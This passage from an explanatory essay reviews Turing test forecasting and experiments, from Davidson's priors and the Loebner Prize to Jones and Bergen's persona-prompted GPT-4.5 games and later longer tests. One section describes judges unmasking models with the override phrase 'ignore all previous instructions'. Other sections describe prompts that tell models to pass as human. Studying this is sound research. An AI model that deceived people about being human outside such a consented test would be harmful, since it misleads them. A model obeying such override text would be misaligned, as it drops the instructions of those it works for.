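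*Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (Davidson, 2021), a study for Open Philanthropy, tries to correct Laplace's rule and use it to forecast artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined as programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human and at no greater cost. Such programs could presumably hold a conversation, so a machine should be at least as likely to pass the Turing test by any given date as AGI is to arrive by then, provided that somebody runs the test.

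Davidson imagines a person who goes into isolation in 1956, when the field began. Each year she learns only how much effort has gone into AI research and that nobody has built AGI. By the end of 2020 she has counted 64 failures, so Laplace's rule gives a 20% chance of AGI by the end of 2036. Davidson thinks this is too high, because the rule gives the first year a 50% chance of success and ambitious projects rarely succeed that soon. The rule's early forecasts also depend on how long a try lasts, which is an arbitrary choice. The rule gives a 91% chance of success in the first ten years if a try lasts one year, but 83% if it lasts two years and 99% if it lasts a month.

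His remedy is to choose the chance for the first try by looking at other difficult projects. If that chance is 1/N, then in the version he mostly uses, the chance of at least one success in m tries after n failures is

m / (N + n + m − 1).

Laplace's rule is the case where N is 2. A lower starting chance also makes failure less surprising, so each failure changes the estimate less. In one of Davidson's examples, a traveller spends ten dry days in a country she knows nothing about. Her estimate of the daily chance of rain should fall to 1/12 if it began at 1/2, but only to 1/60 if it began at 1/50.

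Davidson still had to choose a reference class. The one he considers most relevant is ambitious technology that a serious scientific field is trying to build. He lists 11 successes, with a median completion time of 75 years, and then allows for the failures the list leaves out. His best data are about famous mathematical conjectures, which have about a 1/170 chance of being solved each year, but he thinks these resemble AGI least. He settles on a starting chance of AGI between 1/1,000 and 1/100 a year, with 1/300 as his central figure, and says that all his arguments for this range are fairly weak.

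The table applies these starting chances to the Turing test as it stood in 2002. Davidson did not do this himself, and passing the test may well be easier than building AGI. The last column again begins with a 10% probability that no machine can ever pass.

| Chance of a pass in the first year | Chance of a pass by 2029, if one is possible | Probability in 2002 that a pass is impossible |
|---|---|---|
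| 1/2 (Laplace) | 35% | 85% |
| 1/50 | 22% | 19% |
| 1/100 | 16% | 14% |
| 1/300 | 7% | 12% |
| 1/1,000 | 3% | 10% |

With a sensible starting chance, 52 years of failure are only slight evidence that a pass is impossible, and no reason to expect one soon. If the starting chance is below about 1/100, the forecast for 2029 depends mostly on how hard the forecaster thought the problem was before anyone tried. This supports Davidson's view that "we've been trying for ages and failing" is a weak argument for very low odds. Someone who puts the chance of AGI by 2036 below about 5% must have expected from the outset that it would probably take centuries.

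### Counting effort instead of years

Counting one try per calendar year gives a year with a handful of researchers the same weight as a year with many thousands. Davidson therefore also counts a try each time the total AI research ever done grows by 1%. If the total grows by 4.3% a year, the average rate for American research as a whole, a year contains about four tries. At 11%, roughly the rate suggested by the number of AI papers, it contains about ten. He sets the starting chance so that growth of 4.3% would give the same forecast as counting calendar years. The faster growth of AI research then raises his central estimate for AGI by 2036 from 4% to 8%.

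In a third version, a try is a 1% increase in the most computing anyone has used to develop a single system. Davidson expected computing to become about a hundred times cheaper between 2020 and 2036, and companies to spend much more on it, so this version has many tries in those years. Its central estimate for AGI by 2036 is 15%, partly because he gives half the weight to variants that start counting much later than 1956 and so leave out most of the failures. When he combines all three versions and gives a 10% weight to AGI being impossible, he gets 8%, with a range from 1% to 18%. His central estimate for AGI by 2100 is only 20%.

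Counting effort partly solves the problem of the growing boy, because better-equipped years count for more. But Davidson still gives each try the same unknown chance of success, and he deliberately leaves out what the machines can do. If there is no AGI by the end of 2025, his central estimate for 2036 falls from 8% to 4.6%. In those same five years, language models learned to pass short Turing tests, which the method cannot take into account. Davidson accepts that this kind of evidence may matter more than anything he included, and he offers his figures as a starting point to adjust.

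A harsher critic called the method "useless" in a comment on *Grokking semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, an illustrated guide to the method on the forum LessWrong. The commenter argued that there is no clear-cut "first trial", so it makes no sense to give it a probability, let alone to connect that probability with the success of every later trial. Davidson has a good answer to the first complaint, because he can set the starting chance by asking how likely success is within a century, without picking out a first trial. The second complaint is harder to dismiss, since a failure in 1957 may have very little to do with the chance of success in 2030. Davidson did test models in which researchers must complete several steps in order. After a few decades, their yearly chances of success were within a factor of two of his original ones, but only when he kept the chance of success in the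 first hundred years the same and assumed nothing about how many steps remained.

Another objection would raise the forecast. A commenter on *Report on semi-informative priors for AI timelines*, a summary on the Effective Altruism Forum, proposes counting people who wonder when AGI will arrive, rather than counting years. If their number grows exponentially until AGI arrives, half of them will live within the last doubling before it, so anyone who wonders should suspect that it is close. An enthusiast in 1965 could have used the same argument and been wrong. The argument also assumes that AGI will arrive, the same assumption that led Laplace's rule to give eventual arrival such a high probability.

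### Scoring three forecasters

Base rates could therefore have justified almost any forecast in 2002 from 3% to 78%. Suppose three people that year gave probabilities of 99%, 60% and 5% that a language program would pass a five-minute test with lay judges by the end of 2025. A program has since done so, but that alone doesn't show which of them was right.

The Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for weather forecasts, measures how far each forecast was from the outcome. It is the square of the difference between the forecast and the result, where the result is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. The 60% forecaster, for example, scores (1 − 0.6)² = 0.16. The last column of the table is for a case where each person gives the same probability to ten different events, six of which happen.

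| Forecast | Score if the event happens | Score if it doesn't | Average over ten events, six of which happen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 0.0001 | 0.9801 | 0.39 |
| 60% | 0.16 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| 5% | 0.9025 | 0.0025 | 0.54 |

On the Turing test alone, the 99% forecaster has by far the best score. Over ten events, he does worse than someone who always says 50% and scores 0.25, because his four misses hurt his score far more than his six hits help it. The 60% forecaster is perfectly calibrated and has the best average of the three, but she barely beats the person who always says 50% because she never distinguishes likely events from unlikely ones.

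A single event can show whose forecast was closer, but not who was well calibrated. The forecaster who said 5% may have been badly wrong about machines, or this may have been the one case in twenty that he allowed for. The result still counts against him, because it was about twenty times more likely on the first forecaster's view than on his.

Even a run of successes would not prove that the first forecaster was justified in saying 99%. If events he calls 99% likely happen only 90% of the time, he is wrong ten times as often as he claims, but he still has a 0.9^10 ≈ 35% chance of getting ten independent forecasts in a row right.

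## What the short tests have shown

### The Loebner Prize

The Loebner Prize, which supplied one of the base rates for 2002, was the longest-running Turing test competition. The American businessman Hugh Loebner created it, and the Computer Museum in Boston hosted the first contest in November 1991. Judges typed messages to programs and to hidden people, then ranked them by how human they seemed. The best-ranked program won a small prize, so every contest had a winner even if no judge mistook it for a person.

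Loebner offered larger prizes for passing the test. According to the International Herald Tribune (2001), a program could win a silver medal and $25,000 by fooling half the judges in typed conversation. To win the gold medal and $100,000, it also had to look and sound like a person. No program ever won either medal.

The Computer Museum's *Computers Fool Humans In Restricted Turing Test* (1992) announced that Joseph Weintraub had won the first contest with a program called PC Therapist. The test was "restricted" because each conversation had to stay on one topic. A few judges mistook programs for people, and one mistook a hidden person for a program because the judge thought no human could know so much about Shakespeare.

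Shieber (1993) argued in *Lessons from a Restricted Turing Test* that the competition had no clear purpose, that its design prevented any useful outcome, and that the technology was not ready for it. He had asked Weintraub which questions would expose PC Therapist, and every question Weintraub suggested broke the rules.

The judges remained a problem even after the organisers dropped the restriction. The philosopher Luciano Floridi and two colleagues took part in the 2008 contest and reported that machines and people were easy to tell apart. Kevin Warwick and Huma Shah, who helped to run those tests, reply in *Passing the Turing Test Does Not Mean the End of Humanity* (2015) that the group identified the hidden partners correctly in only five of its nine tests. Their role gave them a reason to defend the tests, but it also gave them access to the score sheets.

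The last contest took place in 2019, and the chatbot Mitsuku won for the fourth year running (Swansea University, *Mitsuku wins 2019 Loebner Prize and Best Overall Chatbot at AISB X*, 2019). OpenAI introduced GPT-3 a year later. The long run of failures is therefore good evidence about chatbots whose designers wrote their rules and replies by hand, but almost no evidence about large language models.

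### Eugene Goostman

In June 2014, the University of Reading organised a larger event at the Royal Society in London. Thirty judges each played one five-minute game against each of five programs. One program, Eugene Goostman, posed as a 13-year-old boy from Odessa in Ukraine. Ten judges, or 33%, failed to identify it as a machine. Warwick declared in the University of Reading's *Turing Test success marks milestone in computing history* (2014) that a machine had passed Turing's test for the first time.

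Goostman had earlier scored 25% in 2008 and 29% in 2012, according to *Eugene Goostman has done it again!*, a blog post about the event. Thirty judges are too few to show that it had improved, or that its true success rate was above 30%, because the 95% confidence interval around ten out of thirty runs from about 19% to 51%.

The scoring was also generous. In *Can machines think?*, Warwick and Shah (2015) explain that judges could mark each partner as human, machine or "unsure", and that "unsure" counted in the machine's favour. Judges could also mark both partners as human, and one robotics expert did so even though the organisers had said that one was a machine. Goostman's 33% is not a win rate, because the judges did not have to choose between the machine and the human witness.

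Under this rule, another program, Cleverbot, scored a point without sending a single message. A technical fault kept it silent for a whole game, and the judge marked it "unsure". Warwick and Shah accept that a computer could in theory pass by staying silent, or even by being switched off. They conclude that a pass has nothing to do with human-level intelligence. But Cleverbot got its point mainly because of the scoring rule. A judge forced to choose would normally have decided that the partner who replied was the human.

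Goostman's character excused most of the program's failures. Vladimir Veselov, one of its creators, said the boy's age "makes it perfectly reasonable that he doesn't know everything", and the boy's imperfect English excused odd replies. When the robotics expert asked Goostman how heavy he was, Goostman answered that his grandfather had taught him not to give out such information, and then asked where the judge was from.

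A machine has less to do when the character it imitates can plausibly say less. Shieber's *No, the Turing Test has not been passed* (2014) recalls a joke by the computer scientist John McCarthy about an earlier program that posed as a paranoid patient. McCarthy claimed that an electric typewriter could imitate a child with severe autism just as well, since it hummed and never answered.

Shieber also points out that the judges were right almost 70% of the time and had very little conversation to judge from. One of them, the computer scientist Luke Hunsberger, estimated that a judge might manage only four or five exchanges with each partner. In a separate chat, Scott Aaronson, another computer scientist, asked Goostman how many legs a camel has and later how many an ant has. Both times the program replied, "Something between 2 and 4. Maybe, three?"

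### Why Kurzweil did not claim victory

When a chatbot was said to have passed the Turing test in 2014, people around the world congratulated Kurzweil on winning his bet with Kapor. A win would have vindicated his most famous forecast and sent $20,000 to a charity of his choice, but in *My view on the chatbot claiming to pass the Turing test*, Kurzweil (2014) called the congratulations premature. He objected that having the chatbot pose as a child who speaks English as a second language effectively restricts the conversation, and that five minutes is long enough to fool naive judges but too short for a proper test.

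He also tried the program himself. When he asked how many marbles would be in a bowl if he added two to the two already there, it replied that it had forgotten the number. It repeatedly said that he had not told it where he lived, although he just had. Warwick and Shah consider such chats unfair because the person already knows that the partner is a machine. That is a reasonable objection to counting them as Turing tests, but a judge who had asked the same questions would have seen the same failures.

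Kurzweil's refusal counts somewhat against the charge that he believes whatever suits him. In an earlier book he had predicted that people would announce passes too soon and that knowledgeable observers, probably including himself, would debunk them. But he had little to lose by refusing. He and Kapor had agreed on far stricter rules for their bet in 2002, so Goostman's score could not have won it for him, and he still had 15 years to win.

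### Judges with one partner

Two-party tests produced higher scores, but these are hard to interpret. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *Computer program passes Turing test* (2014), 1,334 people talked to Cleverbot for four minutes in 2011, and 59% judged it human. Cleverbot reuses what people have typed in earlier conversations, so humans wrote many of its replies.

The figure sounds like a pass until one looks at the real people in the same test, whom judges called human only 63% of the time. If half of all partners had been people, judges would have been right about 63% of the people and 41% of the machines, which gives an overall accuracy of

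(63% + 41%) / 2 = 52%.

The judges may have done so little better than chance because the machine was excellent or because they were poor judges. Including a weaker program in the same test would have helped to show which.

In later two-party games that Jones and Bergen ran with colleagues, judges called the language model GPT-4 human 54% of the time and the newer GPT-4o 77% of the time, when each had a persona prompt. These scores show that people readily accept such a model as human when they have nobody to compare it with. When other researchers ran three-party tests on older language models, judges picked out the machine more than 90% of the time. The prompts and judges differed too, so the format may not explain the whole gap.

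### Jones and Bergen's five-minute games

Jones and Bergen then ran the three-party test on a much larger scale. They released the results as a preprint in March 2025, and the journal *PNAS* published them in May 2026 together with the 15-minute replication. The results came from two studies with a total of 1,023 games. The first study used 126 psychology students at the University of California San Diego, and the second repeated it with 158 people paid through Prolific, a website that recruits research participants.

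Most participants played eight games, four as the judge and four as the human witness. Judges saw both conversations side by side in what looked like an ordinary messaging app, and had up to five minutes. They then picked the witness they thought was human, rated their confidence and gave a reason. Jones and Bergen preregistered both studies, publishing their hypotheses and planned analyses before collecting the data, so they could not later choose whichever analysis made the machines look best.

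A machine that answers instantly gives itself away, so the software delayed each reply. *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, the preprint, gives the formula: one second, plus about 0.3 seconds for each character of the reply, plus about 0.03 seconds for each character of the message it answers, plus a random pause for "thinking". A 20-character reply to a 40-character question would take

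1 + (20 × 0.3) + (40 × 0.03) = 8.2 seconds

before the random pause.

The main models tested were OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and Meta's LLaMa-3.1-405B. Each played some games with a persona prompt and others without one. The persona was a slightly nerdy, introverted 19-year-old who likes video games and does not try very hard to seem human. The persona prompt contained instructions to use some slang, leave out apostrophes and final full stops, keep most replies under five words and not pretend to know much about the world. The prompt without the persona contained only a statement that the model was in a Turing test, an instruction to convince the judge that it was human, and background such as the rules and recent news.

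The other two machines, GPT-4o without a persona and ELIZA, were there for comparison. The table shows how often judges picked each machine as the human.

| Machine | Students | Online participants | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| LLaMa with persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| LLaMa without persona | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% |
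| GPT-4o without persona | 17% | 25% | 21% |

Every machine did worse when students were the judges. Jones and Bergen suggest that the students had more in common with their human witnesses, who were at the same university, so they could ask about the latest slang or where to get lunch on campus. Even so, the students picked GPT-4.5 over a fellow student in more than two-thirds of games.

The games were still very short. They typically had eight messages, about four from each partner, which is roughly as many as Hunsberger estimated for the Goostman event. A model that followed the instruction to keep its replies under five words could win with about twenty words. Judges made small talk in 61% of games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. Most of them hardly used their freedom to ask anything, though Dennett's argument that a machine must be very capable to win assumed that the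 judge would use it.

### Whether a null result is a pass

A pass at the 50% bar is a null result, meaning the experimenters looked for a difference and did not find one. To guard against careless judges, Jones and Bergen included ELIZA, which their judges easily told apart from people.

That safeguard is only partial, because people who can spot a crude program may still miss a subtle difference, or detect it only slightly more often than not. For example, LLaMa won 49 of 108 games with the students (95% confidence interval about 36% to 55%). The judges may have been guessing, or they may have been able to pick the human more than 60% of the time.

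Jones and Bergen made their test more sensitive to such an ability. Judges who were only guessing would do at least this well about 17% of the time. Because two models each had a chance to pass, Jones and Bergen halved this figure to about 8%, which is still above the usual 5% threshold for significance. LLaMa therefore passed with the students by their preregistered rule, but it might have failed in a larger study.

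GPT-4.5 won 74 of 107 games against students and 111 of 147 against online participants. If judges were guessing, win rates this high would each occur less than once in a thousand experiments. GPT-4.5's results alone can therefore support the claim that a machine has passed a five-minute three-party test, without relying on a null result.

### Whose success it was

Both models did far better with the persona prompt, so one could argue that the people who wrote it deserve the credit. Jones and Bergen had also tried five prompts and seven models on the public first and chosen the ones that performed best.

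The preprint called the question of whether to credit the model or the people who wrote its prompt "a distinction without a difference". The more careful *PNAS* version argues that every machine needs instructions, that people also wrote ELIZA's rules, and that engineers could train a model to behave this way without a prompt. But it concedes that even advanced models cannot easily work out for themselves what will seem human, since merely telling them to convince the judge was not enough.

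This defence works for the prediction that machines will pass. Turing predicted what people would be able to program computers to do, and a prompt is a kind of program. The prompt's writers also could not know what a judge would ask, so the model had to compose each reply itself. With the same persona, GPT-4.5 won 73% of its games and LLaMa 56%, so the model mattered as well as the instructions.

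The defence does not extend to a chatbot used as supplied. GPT-4o without a persona won 21% of its games, slightly less than ELIZA. These results do not support the prediction that an assistant would pass for human simply by being clever enough.

The persona also resembles Goostman's, since a laid-back teenager who claims to know little has an excuse for short and ignorant answers. But the excuse helped less here, because judges had to choose between the machine and a real person, so leaving them unsure was not enough. In the student study, the human witnesses were mostly about 20 or 21, and many of them could presumably sound convincingly like a bored young person.

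### Judges who picked ELIZA

The ELIZA effect is people's tendency to credit simple programs with human qualities, as Weizenbaum's secretary did. If it explains why ELIZA won 23% of its games, perhaps the judges were gullible enough to accept anything as human.

Jones and Bergen grant that some judges may have been gullible or inattentive, but the reasons judges gave suggest that many were misled by their own assumptions about machines rather than charmed by ELIZA. Many judged ELIZA to be the human because it did not match their idea of an AI system: they found it sarcastic, or too rude to be a modern assistant. One judge was 87% confident that ELIZA was the human because the other partner, who really was human, seemed too hostile to be a person.

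Inattention cannot explain GPT-4.5's score in any case. Suppose that all of ELIZA's wins came from judges who were guessing, and that everyone else identified it correctly. Guessers pick the machine half the time, so a 23% win rate would mean that judges guessed in 46% of games. If they guessed just as often against GPT-4.5, those games would again contribute 23 percentage points. The other 50 points of its 73% would have to come from the 54% of games in which judges were paying attention, so in those games they would have picked the machine

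50 / 54 ≈ 93% of the time.

The assumption is extreme, but guessing always pulls a win rate towards 50%. Guessing could therefore have helped LLaMa to seem human against the students, but could not have pushed GPT-4.5 well above 50%.

### How a machine can seem more human than a person

A machine can score 73% even though a perfect copy of a human witness would win only half its games. Jones and Bergen explain that judges compare each partner with their own idea of how people and machines behave, so a real person who writes neat sentences may look like a machine to a judge who expects machines to write neatly. The most common reasons for a verdict concerned linguistic style, such as a typo or a casual turn of phrase, and the persona prompt controlled that style.

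People also differ in how human they seem. If two real people competed as witnesses, the more talkative or funnier one might win most games. Jones and Bergen suggest that the human witnesses might have matched the machine if they too had been told to play an introverted 19-year-old. This is plausible, but nobody has shown it.

Strictly speaking, GPT-4.5 was distinguishable from people, because someone who reversed every choice these judges made would have correctly identified the human in 73% of its games. Jones and Bergen acknowledge that one could call this a failure of indistinguishability. But a judge in Turing's game has to identify the human, and these judges usually picked the machine, so it would be odd to fail it for fooling them too often. Still, the success of the reversal strategy suggests that the result could change once people learn what to expect from a language model.

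Jones and Bergen also argue that a machine can't win by simple tricks alone, because it has to seem more human than the real people it competes with. This seems too strong for such short games. When a judge sees four brief replies from each partner and decides by style, the right style can be most of what a machine needs. Their argument would be more convincing if the judges had asked harder questions.

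### Scoring Turing's forecast

Goostman's 33% meets the 30% standard in Turing's 1950 forecast if one accepts the small sample and the points given for "unsure". The pass would then have come 14 years late, which is reasonably close for a forecast of "about fifty years".

Shieber says one could argue that ELIZA fulfilled the forecast in the 1960s, some 35 years early. Jones and Bergen's online participants picked ELIZA as the human in 20 of 73 games, and two more wins would have taken it past 30%. People in the 1960s had never met a chatbot and might have been easier to fool, though the students' 18% suggests that ELIZA would fail with better judges. A program of about 200 lines can nearly meet this standard, so meeting it is too weak a result to show that Turing foresaw the progress of the next half-century.

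The first sound three-party pass at the 50% bar came in 2025, 75 years after Turing made his fifty-year forecast. He did not set that bar in his 1950 forecast, so it would be unfair to mark the forecast wrong for missing it. In 1951 he made a bolder forecast, that judges would find it "extremely difficult to guess", which describes a judge who does little better than chance. On the evidence of these experiments, that forecast came true about 25 years late, for five-minute conversations.

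## Whether longer questioning or better judges unmask the machine

Three research groups have given judges more than five minutes, and in their tests three models passed and one failed. The extra time matters because five minutes of small talk is an easy test, so a sceptic can accept every pass at that length and still expect a machine to fail under proper questioning.

| Test | Model | Character it played | Length of game | Judges right |
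|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temtsin and colleagues | GPT-4-Turbo | a student who writes formally | no limit; 14 minutes on average | 97% |
| Jones and Bergen | GPT-5 | an introverted young person who uses slang | 15 minutes | 41% |
| Jones and Bergen | LLaMa | the same | 15 minutes | 44% |
| Segersven and Henttonen | GPT-5.2 | a casual young Finn | no limit; 30 to 100 minutes | 47%, with 8% undecided |

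The failure came in a test without a time limit, but we can't tell whether longer questioning caused it, because the model, its instructions, the judges and the setting also changed from one test to the next. The first two tests took about the same time and had opposite results.

### One judge in 37

Temtsin and colleagues ran their test at the University of Canterbury in New Zealand and first released the results in January 2025. They recruited 210 people and kept 185, after dropping ten games because of server faults or players misunderstanding their roles. In 37 games a judge questioned a machine and a human witness, and in another 37 a man and a woman. Nobody played more than once. The judge sat in front of two laptops, one for each partner, asked questions for as long as he or she liked, and then stuck a "COMPUTER" note on one and a "HUMAN" note on the other.

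GPT-4-Turbo misled one judge, while the men who pretended to be women misled 21, so the machine fell far short of Turing's standard.

Temtsin and colleagues suggest that other researchers may have reported passes because they used shorter time limits, but their own data offer little support for this. The judge was right in all four games that ended within five minutes. Across both kinds of game, the length of a conversation did not predict whether the judge was right.

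This doesn't show that extra time is useless, because the judges decided when to stop. A judge who spots the machine at once has no reason to continue, while one who is unsure keeps asking. The long games are therefore likely to be the hard ones, and judges may do no better in them even if extra time helps.

The instructions are a more likely reason for the failure. GPT-4-Turbo was instructed to play a student at the university and to answer "in formal language for up to two sentences", but also to make frequent grammatical errors and leave out punctuation, a mix few students use in chat. It was also instructed to wait before answering, but a language model can't do this by itself because the chat software controls when a reply appears. Unless the software added a pause, the replies may have arrived suspiciously fast. Jones and Bergen had built in a delay and chosen their prompt after trying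 several on the public.

A smaller experiment points the same way. According to Rahimov and colleagues, Ricardo Restrepo Echavarría ran ten games over WhatsApp, each lasting about seven minutes, and the judges caught ChatGPT-4 in nine. Ten games is a very small sample, but the result suggests that judges did not need unlimited time to catch a model of that generation.

Temtsin and colleagues think their result may hold for other language models because they regard progress since GPT-4 as incremental. The later passes by GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 are evidence against this, although neither model has taken the Canterbury test. Repeating that test with a newer model and a better prompt would show much more than another comparison between studies.

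### From five minutes to fifteen

Jones and Bergen's longer study gives a better estimate of the effect of time, because much of the design stayed the same. They recruited 205 people through Prolific, who played 396 games. Nobody could end a game early. OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5, so Jones and Bergen used GPT-5 instead, with the same persona prompt. The table compares win rates in this study with those of Prolific participants in the five-minute games.

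| Machine | Five minutes | Fifteen minutes |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, then GPT-5, with persona | 76% | 59% |
| LLaMa with persona | 65% | 56% |
| ELIZA | 27% | 17% |

Both language models passed, since judges did no better than chance against either but easily recognised ELIZA. GPT-5's lead over the human witnesses was barely statistically significant.

Yet all three win rates fell. The first row compares two different models, so it can't isolate the effect of time. The other two rows are a fairer comparison because each has the same machine, with the same instructions, facing people from the same recruitment website. LLaMa's win rate fell by about 9 percentage points and ELIZA's by about 11. Either drop on its own could easily be due to chance. The average drop is about 10 points, with a 95% confidence interval from roughly 1 to 18, assuming the games are independent.

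Ten more minutes therefore probably helped the judges a little. The evidence isn't strong, because each person played several games and the longer study took place later, when people may have known more about chatbots. In the five-minute study, judges facing LLaMa also did better in games that lasted longer. But in the 15-minute games, judges who exchanged more messages were no more accurate.

A small effect over fifteen minutes could still become a large one over several hours. Suppose a model gives itself away in one reply out of fifty, and that the judge always recognises the slip when it comes. If she never sees one, she guesses. A five-minute game gives her about four replies, so her chance of seeing a slip is

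1 − 0.98^4 ≈ 0.08, or 8%,

and she picks the human 54% of the time. With the eleven replies of a typical 15-minute game, she sees a slip 20% of the time and is right 60% of the time. With a hundred replies she sees one 87% of the time and is right 93% of the time. An experimenter with a small sample could easily record the first two results as passes, although the same machine would fail badly in the third.

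Real conversations may not work like this. A model might make most of its mistakes early and then play its character consistently, or it might contradict something it wrote an hour earlier. People also forget what they have written, so a judge who relies on contradictions will sometimes mistake the human witness for the machine.

### A pass in Finnish

Segersven and Henttonen expected their machine to fail and published that prediction before collecting data. Language models learn from far less Finnish than English, and everyday spoken Finnish differs a good deal from written Finnish. In earlier imitation games, even the children of Somali immigrants, who had grown up in Finland, found it hard to pass as members of the Finnish majority.

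The experiment took place online in May 2026. Each of the 36 participants played judge and human witness at once, switching between the two roles on the same screen. A judge's question went to both partners, and both answers appeared together, so judges could not use reply speed to identify the machine.

Segersven and Henttonen asked the model to suggest a prompt for a Turing test instead of inventing a persona themselves. It proposed an ordinary Finn aged between 18 and 35 who writes briefly, hesitates, forgets details and sometimes dodges a question. The researchers added only that each answer should be about as long as the human witness's, which they acknowledge may have helped the machine. Because the model proposed the persona, the study weakens the objection that the people who write the prompt deserve the credit for a pass.

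At the end, 17 judges were right, 16 were wrong and 3 were undecided. Segersven and Henttonen score a right verdict as 1, a wrong one as −1 and an undecided one as 0, so pure guessing averages zero. The mean score was

(17 − 16) / 36 ≈ 0.03,

with a standard deviation (a measure of how widely the scores vary) of 0.97. Dividing that by the square root of 36 gives a standard error of about 0.16. The 95% confidence interval is then

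0.03 ± 2.03 × 0.16, or about −0.30 to 0.36.

If every judge reaches a verdict, a score of 0.36, at one end of the interval, means 68% are right and 32% are wrong. The experiment therefore can't distinguish a machine that nobody can detect from one that two out of three judges would identify. At the other end of the interval, the machine would win about 65% of its games.

The judges' questioning was also less thorough than the long playing times suggest, because each judge typically asked only five questions and had to answer another person's questions too.

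### Which questions worked

The judges' questions may matter more than the length of the conversation. Jones and Bergen sorted their five-minute games by the judge's strategy. Judges did best when they wrote something strange, such as nonsense words or random letters, or tried a "jailbreak", a message such as "ignore all previous instructions" that is meant to make a model drop its instructions. A language model receives both its instructions and the judge's messages as text, so it may follow the judge's message instead of its instructions, while a person will probably ask what the judge means.

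Few judges tried these tricks, and those who did may have been better at the game anyway. For example, the students asked more questions about logic and mathematics than the online participants did, but they were also more accurate with all but one of the strategies, so someone who copied their questions might not match their results.

Questions about the weather and about human experiences were among the least useful, as were most of the questions people ask to get to know someone. Judges most often cited writing style as the reason for their verdicts, but they were most accurate when they cited how directly a partner dealt with questions, or something the partner didn't know. One judge correctly reasoned that a partner was human because it didn't know something "that any AI should know".

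The Finnish judges made the same kind of mistake when judging style. Segersven and Henttonen classified each of 178 verdicts by its main reason and scored them on the same scale, from −1 to 1.

| Basis of the verdict | Number of verdicts | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Language, such as slang, grammar and typing errors | 58 | −0.35 |
| Signs of a personal life, such as memories, feelings and tastes | 73 | 0.14 |
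| What language models can and cannot do | 24 | 0.29 |
| Evidence of a body and physical surroundings | 14 | 0.00 |
| Consistency with earlier answers | 9 | −0.11 |

The result for knowledge of language models looks the best, but it falls just short of the usual standard for statistical significance. The result for language is much clearer. Judges treated everyday spoken Finnish as a sign of a human in 23 verdicts, of which only two were right, 15 were wrong and six were undecided.

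In one game, a judge asked what advice the partners would give their ten-year-old selves. One wrote, in casual Finnish with a missing comma, that it was no use worrying about what other people think. The other recommended taking up exercise earlier and buying Bitcoin on turning 18. The judge ignored the advice and chose the first partner as the human because of its spelling and slang. In older imitation games between groups of people, language had been the most reliable clue, because outsiders rarely get a local way of speaking right. Many judges had not realised that a language model can get it right.

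The judges might have done somewhat better if they had ignored language as a clue. Of all 178 verdicts, 66 were right and 70 wrong, an overall score of about −0.02. Leaving out the 58 based on language gives the other 120 a score of about 0.14, a modest advantage equivalent to being right 57% of the time if nobody is undecided. Judges who learned to ignore slang would therefore still need better questions.

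### Paid, practised and expert judges

Jones and Bergen found that judges who said they knew a lot about language models, or who used chatbots often, were not consistently better at spotting the machine in either the five-minute or the 15-minute games. This is evidence about ordinary users who consider themselves well informed. It is much weaker evidence about people who study the models' mistakes for a living, since such a sample would include few if any of them.

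Higher pay may help judges recognise the machine. In the two tests by Rahimov and colleagues, the better-paid judges were more accurate. They took the enhanced test, in which a right answer doubled their pay from 50 cents to a dollar. When the model was told to imitate a person, 18 of 41 judges (44%) recognised it in the simple test, against 22 of 31 (71%) in the enhanced one. Without those instructions, the figures were 68% and 93%.

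The enhanced test changed several things besides pay, and the machine was weak. Rahimov and colleagues used Llama 3.2 1B, which has about a billion parameters, while the LLaMa model in Jones and Bergen's tests has 405 billion. If a model this small can fool more than half of the judges in a two-minute chat, the simple test is very easy. But the enhanced test's success against it doesn't show that a bonus would help judges identify GPT-5.

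Rahimov and colleagues also criticise Jones and Bergen for letting people judge several games in a row, and point out that the judges got worse as they went on. But repeating a task doesn't train people if they never learn how well they did. Jones and Bergen suggest that future experiments give judges practice with feedback, offer bonuses, or recruit experts in AI or psychology.

A proposal in the *Proceedings of 1st Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence through Theory of Mind* (2025) has two phases. Researchers would first test people to find those who can reliably tell machines from humans. The machines would then face only those judges. The second phase matters because some people will do well in the first by luck. If 100 people each judged eight games by guessing, each would have a 9/256 ≈ 3.5% chance of getting at least seven right, so three or four would probably look like experts.

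If skilled judges do exist, the average results so far could easily hide them. Suppose one judge in ten always recognises GPT-5, and that the other nine, misled by its style, are right only 34% of the time. Overall accuracy is then

0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.34 ≈ 0.41, or 41%,

which is the figure that Jones and Bergen reported. A machine can therefore pass with the average judge even if some people would never fall for it. For the prediction about an average judge in Turing's 1950 paper, this makes no difference. For a bet with chosen judges, it could decide the outcome.

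Rahimov and colleagues would go further and let both partners use the internet and other AI systems, order goods online, build websites, or talk by voice and video. The judge would have experience detecting language models, and the human witness might be a specialist such as a software engineer. They call the most ambitious version the "Ultimate Turing Test". Some of these changes would make the typed test stricter, but others would test abilities other than conversation. For example, a machine could fail because its video looked wrong.

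### Chatbots as judges

Current chatbots are poor judges of whether they are talking to a human or a machine. The Russian business publication Инк describes an experiment by four researchers at Université Paris Cité in which seven chatbots, including ChatGPT 4.5, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro, each asked hidden partners up to ten questions. The chatbots were told that their partners might lie. The partners were 20 volunteers and the same seven models.

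The chatbot judges caught a machine in only 3 of 98 tests. In those three, the machine had received a short instruction to behave like a human, and its tidy, structured answers revealed it. No judge caught a machine that had been given a detailed persona, that of a 21-year-old runner who plays jazz trumpet and makes typing errors. Machines with this persona averaged 39 words per answer, almost the same as the volunteers' 38. On average, the judges accepted machines as human more often than they accepted real people.

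Speech gave similar results. In *Human or Machine?* (2026), people who listened to recorded conversations were right 73% of the time, while nine AI models averaged 45%. Some of the models called nearly everything human, and the best, Gemini 2.5 Pro, reached 63%. *Inverse Turing Bench* (2026) tests automated judges on a fixed set of 557 pairs of conversations from Jones and Bergen's games, so the judges can't choose the questions.

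A general chatbot has probably had little or no practice at telling human answers from machine ones. An October 2026 study of perception and language found that programs trained on labelled human and machine answers do much better.

### Questions about bodies and lives

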